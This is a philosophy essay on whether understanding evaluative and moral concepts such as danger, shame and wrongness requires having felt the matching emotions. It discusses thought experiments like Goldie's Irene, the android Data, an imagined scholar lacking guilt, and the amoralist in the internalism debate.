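Words like "frightening", "shameful" and "disgusting" have a reaction built into them, while the word "red" shows no connection to an experience. Tappolet, in *Value and emotions*, writes that concepts like frightening and shameful "wear their response-dependence on their sleeves". Like emotions, these concepts also divide into positive and negative, and they come in degrees. A performance can be more or less admirable, just as people can admire it more or less. If any concepts require their users to have had a certain reaction, these are the most likely to.

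### Irene on the ice

Goldie (2002), in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, makes the case by analogy with Mary. His scientist, Irene, studies ice and had such a coddled upbringing that she has never felt fear. She knows every danger of walking on ice. She also knows the psychology of fear, including that people in danger usually feel it and that it makes them try to get away. Then one day, out on the ice, she feels afraid for the first time.

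Irene now knows what fear is like, and few people would deny that she has learned something. But Goldie also claims that she understands the danger of the ice "in a new way". Before, she knew that the ice merited fear, but she had only a theoretical idea of what fear was. He compares the change to suddenly seeing a face in the surface of the moon. He needs a change this thorough because he is arguing against what he calls add-on theories, on which being afraid of the ice is thinking that it is dangerous and also having a certain feeling. If her fear transforms the thought itself, those theories are wrong.

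Blaiklock objects that Goldie conflates two comparisons. One is between thinking that the ice is dangerous while afraid and thinking so calmly, which concerns how people use a concept. The other is between Irene's thoughts before and after her first fear, which concerns how she acquires an understanding of it. Michael Brady criticised Goldie's claim about use. A skater who was afraid at noon and is calm by dinner seems to think the same thing about the ice at both times, and it is hard to see how the feeling could change what she thinks. However, Brady's skater has felt fear before, so his objection doesn't apply to Irene's first experience of fear. Goldie can drop the claim about use and keep the one about acquisition.

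He must then say what Irene acquires, and Blaiklock tries out two answers for him. Perhaps she can now pick out dangerous things by being afraid of them, as Mary can now pick out red things by looking. This is useful because fear may draw her attention to a creak underfoot before she has calculated anything. But people fear plenty of harmless things and stay calm around dangerous ones. So Irene will have to keep checking her fear against what she knows about ice, whereas Mary will rarely need her spectrometer again. The new ability also doesn't change Irene's earlier understanding of danger.

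The other answer is that to think of the ice as dangerous is to think of it as meriting fear, and Irene now knows what fear feels like. Blaiklock accepts that this improves her understanding but denies that it transforms it. Suppose fear had felt the way shame does. Irene would then have learned that dangerous things merit *that* feeling, and the rest of Goldie's account would stay the same. It looks as though she has filled a gap in a concept of danger she already had.

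Lacking an experience matters more in some cases than in others. Blaiklock imagines Harriet, a materials scientist who knows all about gold but has never seen any. She learns only a little when somebody hands her a piece, because many things that look like gold aren't. Copernicium is an even clearer case. Physicists have made so little of this unstable element that nobody has ever seen it, and it may not make sense to ask what it looks like. Yet nobody thinks this leaves a gap in our understanding of it. Harriet learns less than Mary does, and Goldie has to show that Irene's case is closer to Mary's than to Harriet's.

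### Danger without fear

The concept of danger may not depend on fear. On one view that Blaiklock discusses, a thing is dangerous to you if it is likely to harm you. An insurance company can work out how dangerous a frozen lake is from the accident records. If this view is right, Irene understood danger as well as anybody before she set foot on the ice.

Goldie could reply that he should have talked about the *fearsome*, meaning whatever merits fear. That concept is defined in terms of fear, and Blaiklock thinks Goldie's position may be stronger here. But if things merit fear roughly because they threaten serious harm, Irene could have worked out what was fearsome from her knowledge of harm, and her first fear would again teach her only what fear feels like.

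This makes fear a poor example for Goldie's purposes, because we have a fairly good independent idea of what fear is for. Accident records help show what is dangerous, but we have no similar records of what is shameful or disgusting. Finding out whether a habit spreads disease doesn't settle whether it is disgusting, since plenty of harmless habits are disgusting and some dangerous ones aren't.

### Creatures with no emotions at all

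Other philosophers have imagined someone who lacks every emotion. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni (2012), whom Blaiklock quotes, describe a creature that has never felt anything but still makes evaluative judgments. They allow that it understands something by these judgments, but not "the point of our evaluative practices". Michelle Montague (2016) supposes that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has no emotions. She thinks he can say what is good or bad, and even know it, but cannot really know what value and disvalue are. Her contrast resembles Russell's distinction between knowing truths about a shade of colour and knowing the shade itself.

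Blaiklock calls the views behind these cases *emotional experientialism*, the claim that emotional experience plays an essential part in understanding evaluative concepts. He sorts its versions in two ways. A *specific* version links each concept with its own emotion, such as "shameful" with shame, while a *general* version requires only that a person has felt some emotion. On a *strong* version, a person who lacks the required experience does not understand the concept at all, while on a *weak* version she lacks only a certain kind of understanding.

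| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Before her first fear, Irene has no understanding of "fearsome" | Before her first fear, Irene has only a theoretical understanding of "fearsome" (Goldie, though he writes of "dangerous") |
| General | Data has no understanding of any evaluative concept | Data can apply evaluative concepts but misses something about all of them (Deonna and Teroni, Montague, Blaiklock) |

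Anyone who accepts a specific version has to accept the general version of the same strength, at least for concepts that have a matching emotion, because Data lacks every emotion, including fear and shame. But someone can accept the general version without accepting the specific one, because Data might miss something that Irene has understood since childhood from being happy, bored and disappointed.

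Deonna and Teroni's remark about the *point* of evaluation supports only a weak version. A woman with no interest in cricket may know the rules well enough to umpire a match. She doesn't see why anybody cares who wins, but she has the concept of a no-ball and applies it better than most spectators. The emotionless creature could be in the same position with "shameful", unless the point of calling things shameful is part of what the word means.

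Blaiklock distinguishes understanding *that* an emotion is appropriate from understanding *why* it is, and argues that the creature lacks the second. With only a theoretical understanding, she may know that shame is appropriate when someone betrays a friend. To understand why, she would need to know what it is like to value something. He takes valuing something to involve being emotionally vulnerable to it, as a person who values a friendship can be hurt or delighted by how it goes. Without any such vulnerability, the creature would find our emotions unintelligible even when she knew which were appropriate.

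The creature could offer her own explanation, for example that shame makes us better off by discouraging betrayal. But this is the wrong kind of reason, because the usefulness of shame doesn't show that betrayal is shameful. Tappolet notes that a person can similarly have a prudential reason to admire something that isn't admirable, as the subjects of a vain dictator might. Blaiklock's position is less secure if people who do value friendship have no further explanation either. They might just find shame the natural thing to feel, and then the creature would lack the feeling but wouldn't be missing any explanation that they have.

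### What imagination can supply

Blaiklock accepts the general, weak version but rejects the specific ones, because he thinks a person can sometimes imagine an emotion she has never had, such as grief. He calls this *dramatic imagination*, which involves taking up someone else's perspective and imagining the experiences that go with it. He also argues that an evaluative concept often relates to a range of emotions, so someone who lacks one of them can still have the concept.

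If he is right, Irene could have had a fair idea of fear before she went out on the ice. Goldie thinks she could imagine other people's fear "from the inside" only afterwards. The answer may differ from one emotion to another. Grief seems to include love, longing and sadness, each of which a person can feel separately. Fear seems simpler, and it is less clear which feelings Irene could combine to imagine it. If she had often been worried, imagining fear might be like imagining red after seeing orange and purple. If her upbringing had spared her worry as well, she might have had no feeling close enough to start from. Real patients who cannot feel fear are a better test than Irene, because philosophers can stipulate whatever they like about her.

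Data has no emotions to build on, so Blaiklock can hold that he lacks something that Irene could get for herself.

### Judging while feeling

Zagzebski (2003), in *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, gives emotion a larger part than Blaiklock does. She wants to explain how a moral judgment can be true or false and also move people to act. She starts with what she calls *ground level* judgments, such as "She is pitiful" or "That remark is rude". A person makes these judgments when face to face with the thing judged, and they express the emotion she is feeling. On Zagzebski's account, to pity someone is to see that person, with feeling, as pitiful. The concepts in these judgments are *thick affective concepts*, whose cognitive and affective sides can't be separated.

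Concepts like "rude" have a cognitive side, so a person can apply them wrongly. Zagzebski contrasts "rude" with "nauseating". If something makes you feel sick, it is nauseating to you, whatever else is true of it. But a remark may offend you without being rude, because a rude remark must also meet a descriptive condition, such as showing a lack of respect.

People also call things pitiful without feeling any pity. Zagzebski explains this by a process she calls *thinning*. In a thinned, or Level 2, judgment, a person still uses the concept but no longer expresses the emotion. As quoted in a commentary in the online review service BEARS, she says that nobody can see something *as* contemptible without feeling contempt, but one can see *that* it is contemptible without feeling it. At a further stage, people judge in thin terms such as "good" and "bad". She thinks people need thinned judgments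 to reason and communicate about morality, but that thinning also lets them judge without being moved.

She thinks thinned judgments still depend on emotion. Blaiklock reports her as holding that a person who calls someone pitiful without feeling pity must have a "memory trace" of the feeling, a faint copy like the one we use to imagine red. On this view, a person who had never felt pity would have no such trace and could not understand the judgment at all.

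Blaiklock replies that Irene seems to be a counterexample, since she could judge the ice dangerous before she had any fear to remember. Zagzebski could answer that Irene only seemed to understand her own judgment, but this answer would need an argument, and Blaiklock doubts there is a good one. It is also implausible that a person has to call up a copy of pity each time she uses the word.

Blaiklock's deeper objection concerns judgments that go against a person's feelings. A child might say "pitiful" whenever she feels pity and at no other time, without it ever having occurred to her that her pity could be misplaced. She is using "pitiful" the way Zagzebski says we use "nauseating", to report what a thing does to her. To judge that someone is pitiful, she must already have some idea that a person can be pitiful without her feeling pity, and that she can feel pity for someone who isn't pitiful.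 Zagzebski's account introduces this idea only at Level 2, but ground-level judgments need it too if they are to be judgments about the person. Some emotions also seem to require a good deal of prior understanding. It is hard to take offence in the relevant way without knowing something about what people expect of each other. He thinks it more likely that a child's emotions and her evaluative understanding develop together.

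### Being compelled by an emotion

A philosopher can link a concept to an emotion without requiring that the emotion be present at every judgment, or at the most basic ones. Peacocke's condition for red does this for colour, because it requires a disposition to judge by how things look and still lets people judge the colours of things they can't see. Oliver-Skuse (2017), in *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*, adapts Peacocke's approach to some evaluative concepts. He starts from the idea that such concepts might be identical to affective concepts, which he thinks follows naturally from neo-sentimentalism but is unstable. He therefore gives up the identity and puts emotion into the possession condition:

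A thinker possesses an evaluative concept of this kind only if she is rationally compelled to form evaluative beliefs in response to certain emotions.

The condition would apply to the concepts *shameful* and *disgusting* roughly as follows:

- *Shameful.* When she feels shame about something she has done, the shame rationally compels her to believe that what she did was shameful.
- *Disgusting.* When she feels disgust at something, the disgust rationally compels her to believe that it is disgusting.

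The word "rationally" presumably means that her shame has to be her reason for the belief. It isn't enough for shame to regularly cause the belief indirectly, for instance by making her look up the word in an etiquette guide. The condition also needs a qualification like Peacocke's "as long as she takes the conditions to be normal". A man may feel ashamed of his accent while knowing that he has only absorbed other people's snobbery. He isn't compelled to believe that his accent is shameful, even though he understands the concept.

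With that clause added, Oliver-Skuse can account for people who judge against their feelings, and also for people who judge calmly, provided that they would form the belief if they did feel the emotion. But Data fails the condition even if he never misapplies the word "shameful", because he bases his judgments on what he has learned about human norms and not on any feeling of shame. Similarly, Nordby did not call his shirts red because of how they looked to him.

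The condition's implications are less clear for someone who could feel shame but never has. Marianna saw red paint without knowing that it was red, but a first experience of shame would be easier to identify, because the person would know what she had just done, feel her face burn and want to hide. If she had read enough about shame, she would at once call the feeling shame. She might then conclude that she had done something shameful, because people who feel shame often have. But she would be treating her shame as the woman with the colour meter treats its screen, as a sign whose meaning she has learned from others. On Peacocke's theory, she must find the step from experience to judgment compelling without relying on a further belief of this kind. If Oliver-Skuse's condition works in the same way, she meets it only when she no longer needs that belief, which could take one episode of shame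 or several.

The condition is most plausible for concepts whose application people can't check by any method other than having the response. Tappolet takes up David Wiggins's suggestion that when we try to find out whether something is admirable, we have nothing more fundamental to appeal to than admiration. This seems right for "disgusting" as well, but not for "dangerous", since accident records can show that something everyone fears is safe. That is less of a problem for Oliver-Skuse because he makes his claim only about *some* evaluative concepts. "Shameful" may fall in between. We can often argue about whether an act was shameful by pointing to cowardice or a broken promise, but someone who accepted every such point could still ask whether shame was called for.

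There is also a risk of circularity. If feeling shame consisted partly in judging that one had done something shameful, a person would need the concept of the shameful before she could meet the condition for having it. Tappolet raises the same difficulty for definitions that mention emotions, and avoids it by treating emotions as a kind of perception, so that someone can experience a thing as disgusting without yet having the concept of the disgusting. A toddler who spits out a slug fits this description well. Shame is harder to treat this way, because a child with no idea that she has fallen short in anyone's eyes seems merely uncomfortable. As with red, the condition could still be correct as a requirement, but it would not explain how the child gets from discomfort to the concept.

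Ball would say that Data has the concept anyway. Data can agree with the crew that a betrayal was shameful, disagree with them about another case, and accept correction, as Mary can when she talks about red. If this is enough to possess the concept, Oliver-Skuse has described what it takes to master it rather than to possess it.

### Borrowing a concept from people who feel

If Data has the concept *shameful* in this way, he has borrowed it. McGonigal (2005), in *Moral facts and suitably informed subjects*, defends a limit on such borrowing while criticising Alison Denham's book *Metaphor and Moral Experience* (2000). Denham holds that moral facts depend on the judgments of ideal subjects. These subjects know everything relevant, including, through empathic imagination, what other people's concerns are like from the inside. They also judge directly, without applying a rule, as we see at once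 that some lines on paper make a rabbit.

Denham says of a man who can never judge in this direct way that he uses moral words as people born blind use colour words. His use is parasitic on that of people who can. She also says that nobody is ever as well informed as her ideal subjects. McGonigal adds what he calls the *Actuality Principle*: a person can borrow a concept from others who judge directly only if those others actually exist. He argues from these premises as follows:

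1. Since we are never in the position of an ideal subject, we never form direct beliefs about the moral facts.
2. So either we have no moral concepts, or we borrow them from ideal subjects, who do form such beliefs.
3. Ideal subjects are purely hypothetical.
4. We can't borrow concepts from purely hypothetical subjects.
5. So we have no moral concepts.

If we have no moral concepts, our moral talk can't be true or false, and there are no moral facts for ideal subjects to determine. Denham's account would then undermine itself.

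McGonigal defends the Actuality Principle with an example about a Martian who can detect a property of sounds that we can't. We could learn to track the property by spending time with him while he pointed out examples and corrected our guesses, but not by asking ourselves what such a Martian would say if one existed. To ask that, we would have to pick him out as the one who detects *that* property, and we don't yet have the concept. By the same principle, none of us can have Fred's concept of red1, because Jackson invented Fred.

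The weakest step is probably McGonigal's claim that we never form direct beliefs about moral facts. Denham's ideal subjects have full information and judge directly, but a person can judge directly without full information. Someone who sees a boy torment a cat may see at once that this is cruel, though there is much she doesn't know about the boy. McGonigal has some support from Denham's text, because Denham describes ordinary moral judgment as an attempt to discern how things would strike somebody who took everything relevant into account. If Denham dropped that description, ordinary people could judge directly, and nobody would need to borrow from an ideal subject.

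McGonigal considers another reply Denham could give, which is that real people are perhaps sometimes in ideal conditions, though nobody could ever be justified in believing that they were. There would then be actual people to borrow from. But McGonigal argues that if we can't tell who is in ideal conditions, we have no grounds for insisting that whenever two people disagree about a moral matter, at least one of them must be ignorant, mistaken or thinking badly. Denham would then lose a feature that she counts as an advantage over Michael Smith's similar theory.

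The Actuality Principle doesn't depend on Denham's theory, and it also bears on Data. He can borrow *shameful* because he works among people who feel shame and will correct him when he misapplies the word. A planet of androids like him, who had never met a creature with feelings, could write down the formula "x is shameful if and only if x merits shame". But nobody could teach them what shame was, and they would have no cases from which to learn what merits it.

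## A person who knows every moral verdict and has never felt one

Data, the android, had no emotions at all, so his case can't show what guilt and indignation in particular add to moral thought. A closer counterpart to Mary would have ordinary emotions except those two.

Edith, an imaginary scholar of morality, has taken a drug since infancy that blocks only guilt and indignation. She has been happy, frightened and lonely, and she is fond of her friends. She knows which acts people condemn, what reasons they give, and everything psychologists could find out about these two emotions. One afternoon she lets a junior colleague take the blame for her own mistake. She knows that nearly everyone would call this wrong, and why. That evening the drug wears off, and she feels guilty for the first time.

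Philosophers have discussed similar cases. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell (2012), in *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics*, discuss "Moral-Mary", who knows every truth that can be stated without moral terms but has no moral concepts until somebody gives them to her. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, compares Jackson's Mary with Jean Valjean, the ex-convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who steals an orphan boy's only coin. Valjean knows that this is wrong and shrugs it off. Only later, as he lies awake weeping with guilt and shame, does the wrongness become fully clear to him. Unlike Edith, who has never felt guilt, Valjean may well have felt it before prison hardened him. Edith also differs from Moral-Mary, because it is an open question whether Edith lacks moral concepts.

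Edith can't tell from the verdicts alone which of them are true. Some people condemn eating meat and others don't, and she can recite the case for both sides. But dispositionalism, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) lists among the main forms of sentimentalism, treats moral talk as factual talk about our emotional dispositions. Nobody knows more about those than Edith, so on this theory she knew all the moral facts. Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer hold instead that moral judgments are made up of emotions, and on their view she had never made a fully moral judgment about guilt-worthy acts. They appeal to psychological evidence, but Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary for moral judgment. If Eggers is right, we can allow that Edith made moral judgments and ask what her first guilt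 added to them.

### Skills she might gain

According to Lewis's ability reply, feeling guilt for the first time gives Edith new abilities rather than information. She can now remember, recognise and imagine guilt. But these abilities concern a feeling, and a moral version of the reply needs abilities that concern wrongs. Edith might now be able to notice wrongs without looking for them, imagine being wronged, or judge cases that nobody has judged before.

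Noticing wrongs seems to depend more on practice than on feeling. Proofreaders learn to spot misprints that other people miss, and Edith could learn to spot broken promises and unfair shares. Guilt and indignation would make this easier, because they would draw her attention to a wrong even while she was thinking about something else. A sighted person's eye goes to the one red coat in a crowd, while the woman with the colour meter has to check each coat. But if Edith keeps checking, she may notice more than a man who is indignant mainly about slights to himself.

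She could probably imagine being wronged as well, at least roughly. Friends have hurt her, and she has lost her temper with a jammed door. If Blaiklock is right about dramatic imagination, she could combine those feelings with the thought that someone has treated her unfairly and come fairly close to indignation.

Kauppinen expects people who can't feel guilt to struggle with new cases, because they won't fully understand why some acts are out of the question no matter what one wants. Suppose Edith wonders whether to read a dead friend's diary. She can ask whether the friend would have minded, whether it could hurt anyone alive, and whether she promised not to. If the answers support different conclusions, she has no earlier verdict to help her weigh them, whereas other people can imagine reading the diary and notice how bad they feel.

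This gives them an advantage only if their feelings are a good guide. Hutton accepts that people's emotions often don't fit the ethical status of their objects, but argues that people can still form ethical beliefs reliably from emotion. He relies on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a belief or its source. For example, a person who notices that she is tired or jealous can set her anger aside. Edith knows more than anyone about what distorts guilt and indignation, so once she has these feelings she should be unusually good at telling when to distrust them.

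If skills are all she gains, she had moral knowledge before the drug wore off, and she already had some of the skills too.

### Guilt, or wrongness itself

According to the acquaintance reply, Edith becomes directly aware of something she had known only by description. If that thing is guilt, she is like Irene, who knew the dangers of the ice before she knew what fear was like. Edith already knew right and wrong as well as other people do, and has only learned something new about psychology. If it is wrongness, her moral knowledge was incomplete, because she had known wrongness only as "whatever merits guilt and indignation".

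To separate these possibilities, suppose that Edith's first guilt had been unmerited. She has wronged nobody, but she feels guilty for surviving a train crash that killed her brother. She would learn what guilt is like just as well as before, but there would be no wrong for her to become acquainted with. A defender could answer that Mary would learn how red looks even from a hallucinated tomato, so unmerited guilt might still reveal what wrongness is. But if Edith can learn this without having done anything wrong, it is hard to see why we should say that she has become acquainted with wrongness as well as guilt.

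Kauppinen once defended a theory that emotions are much like perceptions of value, but now gives two reasons against it. First, "I saw it" is a good answer to the question of how you know a shirt is red, but "I felt guilty" is a poor answer to the question of how you know you did wrong, and people can sensibly ask you to justify the guilt. Second, you can say what seeing a dog is like by describing the dog, but to say what fear is like, you have to mention your own reactions as well as the danger.

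Kauppinen still thinks that fully grasping value requires feeling, because of what emotions prompt people to do. Guilt prompts a person to make amends in order to repair a relationship. It also prompts her to treat something about the situation as a "presumptively decisive" reason for doing so, meaning a reason to act on unless weighty considerations count against it. Values call for action by their nature, so he argues that only an experience that itself calls for a response can make this plain. When Edith feels guilty and goes along with the feeling, her colleague's undeserved blame strikes her as a reason to own up. On this view, she already knew that she had done wrong but hadn't fully grasped it. Kauppinen thinks this matters in practice, because people who merely know that something is wrong find it easier to look for a loophole.

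It is less clear that Edith needs guilt for this. Her fondness for her colleague might also have made the blame strike her as a reason to own up. Kauppinen could reply that fondness makes her want to help someone in trouble, whereas guilt makes her want to put right something she did. But people feel guilt at their own wrongs and indignation at other people's, and the two feelings are very different. If each reveals what wrongness is, wrongness is more like squareness than redness, since we can both see and feel that a tile is square. Nobody thinks that a blind person who has handled square tiles lacks the concept of a square, so Edith might have been able to do without one of the two feelings, but the drug blocked both.

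### A new concept

According to the new-concept reply, Edith's first guilt gives her a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell ask whether a new concept is enough to explain what Moral-Mary learns. A new concept isn't enough in the colour case, because someone like Marianna can have the phenomenal concept of red and still not know that tomatoes look that way.

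Yetter-Chappell and Chappell argue that Moral-Mary could have every moral concept and still lack moral knowledge, even if the basic moral principles are a priori, as many philosophers think. An ideally rational thinker who had the concepts could work out such principles, but they argue that "ideally rational" is ambiguous. A *procedurally* rational thinker understands her concepts and makes no mistakes in logic. A *substantively* rational one also has the right insights into truths that logic and meaning leave open. If Moral-Mary is only procedurally rational, she can't decide between consequentialism, on which only the results of acts matter, and deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, because someone can hold either view without contradiction.

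Yetter-Chappell and Chappell aren't naturalists, but they think this gap could help naturalists, who hold that moral properties are natural properties. A naturalist could say that we have two sets of concepts for the same properties, and that we can't work out how the concepts match up from logic and competence with both sets alone. The naturalist would then need to explain what makes a concept moral. One possibility Yetter-Chappell and Chappell mention is the concept's role in guiding action together with the feel of guilt, obligation and righteous anger. On this view, Edith had at best part of the concept of wrongness while she was on the drug. She knew the facts that make moral beliefs true but couldn't have the beliefs.

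Feeling guilt for the first time wouldn't make Edith a good moral judge, though. The same view allows two people to share a moral concept and apply it to very different acts, with one of them badly mistaken. Edith could acquire the full concept and still not know whether she should eat meat.

Ball would say that Edith had the concept all along, because she learned the word "wrong" from people who have it. He said the same about Mary and "red", but a moral word is harder to borrow. Mary can find out whether something is red by asking people with normal eyes in good light, who will nearly always agree, but Edith has no such group to rely on for what is wrong.

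Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons illustrate the difference with a thought experiment, which Yetter-Chappell and Chappell retell. Suppose that praise and blame are regulated in our society by whether acts produce the most happiness, and on a distant planet by whether acts conform to Kant's moral law. If "right" meant whatever regulates a community's praise, both communities would be speaking truly and would have nothing to argue about. Yet they seem to disagree. By contrast, if the clear liquid in the other planet's rivers were not H2O, the two communities would just be using "water" for different substances.

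Having the concept of wrongness can't consist only in using the word as one's community does, because a competent speaker has to allow that everyone she learned it from may be mistaken. Edith can do this, since she knows about societies that approved of slavery almost unanimously and can ask whether they were wrong. This is good evidence that she means more by "wrong" than "what people call wrong", though not that she has everything that people who feel guilt have.

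### Where the analogy with colour fails

Edith can also find reasons for thinking that something is wrong, whereas anyone giving Nordby a reason to think a shirt red would have had to rely on how it looked to others or on a measurement. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, uses this difference to object to Michael Smith's theory, on which an act is right if and only if fully rational agents would want us to do it. Jaffro imagines taking a shirt out of a shop to check its colour in daylight. If it is red and he says that it is green, either something is wrong with his eyes or he is pretending. No argument could change how the shirt looks, but arguments can change how people feel about an act. Jaffro quotes Allan Gibbard's remark that we can ask ourselves how to feel about something, and that our feelings are "somewhat responsive to the answer".

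Jaffro also argues that an object has to merit a moral response, but only has to trigger a colour response. Suppose you hate your neighbour's garden gnomes and are wondering whether to tell him. You may decide that fully rational agents would want you to keep quiet, because he has a right to decorate his own garden or because he would be hurt. These reasons are already moral. Jaffro thinks that weighing them is part of the moral response itself, whereas good light is only a condition for seeing colours properly. He allows that beauty may be closer to colour, because criticism can refine a person's taste and so help her see more.

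This difference helps Edith a lot. She can weigh the considerations about the gnomes, change her mind, and change other people's minds. If responding to wrongness is mostly a matter of weighing reasons, she could do most of it on the drug. Her guilt may even have depended on weighing reasons, because if she'd had no idea that she had treated her colleague unfairly, she would probably have felt only uneasy.

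But Jaffro's contrast is less sharp for feelings. A woman who grew up in a strict religious family may feel guilty about working on Sundays for years after deciding there is nothing wrong with it. Her guilt resists argument much as the look of the shirt does, but she can call it unmerited, while it makes no sense to say that a tomato doesn't merit looking red. So Jaffro's objection works best against the "would produce" reading of sentimentalism. A neo-sentimentalist already expects people to argue about which acts merit guilt or indignation, so she can accept nearly everything Jaffro says about reasons and still hold that Edith hadn't fully understood what those acts merit.

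If the basic moral principles are a priori, Edith could also in theory have worked them out by reasoning, whereas Mary can't work out what red looks like, however clever she is. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell add that a fully rational thinker who knows every physical fact can conceive of a world physically just like ours in which nobody is conscious. Such a thinker apparently can't conceive of a world that matches ours in every non-moral respect but where some cruel act that is wrong here is fine. If so, moral facts are linked to the other facts more tightly than facts about experience seem to be, and Edith was never as cut off from moral facts as Mary was from what red looks like.

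### Being told and understanding

Edith might have had moral knowledge and lacked moral understanding. Alison Hills separates the two with a case that *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* (2025) discusses. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to have doubts. She doesn't think them through. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why is a set of abilities. In this case a person who has it could:

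- follow somebody else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that it is wrong from facts about how animals suffer;
- reach a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as testing cosmetics on animals;
- give the right explanation when told that eating meat is wrong;
- give the right explanation for a similar verdict.

None of this requires guilt or indignation, and Edith could probably do it all better than Eleanor's friend. She could also argue just as fluently that eating meat is fine, and she needs some way of deciding which explanation is right, but so does a philosopher with ordinary feelings. So on Hills's account, Edith had both knowledge and understanding, at least where she had reached the right verdict.

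*The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* rejects Hills's account, partly because some wrongs seem too terrible to take in. Most people know that the Holocaust was atrocious but feel that they can't comprehend how atrocious it was. On Hills's account this should be easy to understand, because anyone who knows the history can explain what made the Holocaust atrocious. The article proposes that a person fully grasps a particular moral truth only by having a fitting emotion of the right strength, and no human being can feel enough horror to fully grasp this one. Kauppinen makes a related point about numbers, citing an experiment in which people were willing to give more to save one named child than to save a group of eight.

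However, people also fail to take in sizes that have nothing to do with morality. Both Kauppinen and the article use David Bourget's example of the Sun, which has about 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth. We know the figure but don't grasp it until someone holds up a ball beside an apple seed to show the scale. Perhaps we fail to comprehend millions of murders partly for the same reason. Edith would have this trouble too, but not because she lacked indignation.

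The article treats general principles differently, and this helps Edith's case. Nobody can feel indignant about every lie at once, so grasping that lying is wrong consists in being *disposed* to feel anger or guilt about particular lies, and to feel differently about exceptions, such as a lie to hide a surprise party. A person can have this disposition without ever having the feeling. Most of us grasp that child sacrifice is wrong, though we have never come across a case to be angry about.

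Whether Edith already grasped that lying was wrong depends, then, on how the drug works. A glass packed in straw is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped. Likewise, if the drug only held back feelings she was always disposed to have, she may have grasped her whole life that lying was wrong. If it stopped the disposition from developing, she did not, and she wouldn't acquire the disposition the moment the drug wore off. Since she felt guilty that same evening, the first possibility seems more likely.

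Other philosophers put the missing element somewhere else. According to the article, Errol Lord describes an "appreciative knowledge" that enables a person to have the full range of fitting feelings and desires, and he thinks this knowledge doesn't require understanding. He could say that Edith understood why her act was wrong but did not appreciate it. Nathan Howard holds that moral understanding itself includes a state other than belief, such as a desire. Edith had plenty of desires on the drug, so if the right desire is enough, she could have understood at the time that letting her colleague take the blame was wrong, provided she wanted her colleague not to suffer for something the colleague hadn't done.

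## The amoralist and the blind user of colour words

Edith felt no guilt or indignation while she was on the drug, but she may still have wanted to do the right thing. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes a man who seems to lack that desire, in a story that Bromwich retells in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*. Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. Later she meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk to himself. He tells her wearily that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. When she says that he has a moral obligation to help, he readily agrees, but he can't be bothered. She argues that helping would demand almost nothing of him, and he answers that this isn't really the issue. Afterwards he shows no regret.

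Patrick looks like an amoralist, someone who appears to make sincere moral judgments but is not moved by them at all. Philosophers disagree about whether he really thinks that he ought to help. If having moral concepts requires being moved, he lacks a necessary response, much as the woman with the colour meter lacks the experience of red. The response he lacks is a motive, whatever he may feel.

### Internalism and externalism

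Motivational internalism is the view that a genuine moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, at least in a rational person. Bromwich imagines that on election day you persuade an undecided friend that he morally ought to vote. He thanks you for settling the question and goes home to bed. When you ask about the polls, he says he knows that he ought to vote but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do it. Bromwich expects you to be baffled, because we usually judge whether someone really thinks he ought to do something by whether he is at all inclined to do it.

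Motivational externalists hold that somebody could make a moral judgment without being motivated to act on it, because the motive comes from a separate desire to do what is right, which most people have. This differs from the social externalism that Ball applied to Mary, which concerns how thoughts get their content. *Minds and Morals* (Sawyer 2014) discusses both disputes.

People often fail to do what they think they should, so Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, defends only a weak internalism, on which a moral judgment must bring some desire, however feeble. He also counts many things as desires. A man who thinks it wrong to swear might try to stop, tell other people not to swear, bring up his children not to, or merely wish that he wanted to stop. An amoralist would do and want none of this. Lenman suggests that anyone with a plausible example of an amoralist should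 check whether the person is only partly indifferent. That rules out many everyday examples, such as the bully who admits that he shouldn't taunt a classmate but would be ashamed if his mother found out.

Depression is harder to accommodate. Bromwich mentions a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby, but cannot bring herself to feed the baby regularly. Lenman would say that she at least wants to want to feed the baby, and that if she doesn't even want that, she is an amoralist of a special and perhaps temporary kind. Michael Smith instead builds an exception into internalism. On his version, someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, and depression can make a person irrational in this sense.

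Internalism matters to philosophers partly because it seems to conflict with two other attractive claims. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the conflict that gave his best-known book its title. In simpler words, the claims are these:

1. Moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts.
2. Someone who judges that it is right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
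3. A person is motivated only if she has a suitable desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

If a moral judgment is only a belief, and beliefs don't move people without desires, it is hard to see how the judgment could guarantee a motive. Externalists avoid this problem by denying that it does. David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we should deny it because amoralists are possible, and he thought some actually exist.

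### Hare's inverted commas

R. M. Hare had offered internalists an answer in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He said that such a person may be using "wrong" as if it stood in inverted commas, to mean only what people call wrong. A tourist who sees nothing rude about refusing a second helping can still say that it is "rude" in a certain country, because she is reporting a convention. In the same way, Patrick may be agreeing only that people would count helping the stranger as his duty.

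Brink replied that this doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough. We can imagine someone who regards a demand as a real moral demand, not merely a conventional one, and still doesn't care. She may even think that the convention is mistaken. Suppose she lives among people who eat meat with a clear conscience. She tells them that eating meat is wrong and explains why better than most vegetarians could, but she eats it herself and doesn't care that it's wrong. She can't mean by "wrong" only what her neighbours call wrong, because they don't call eating meat wrong.

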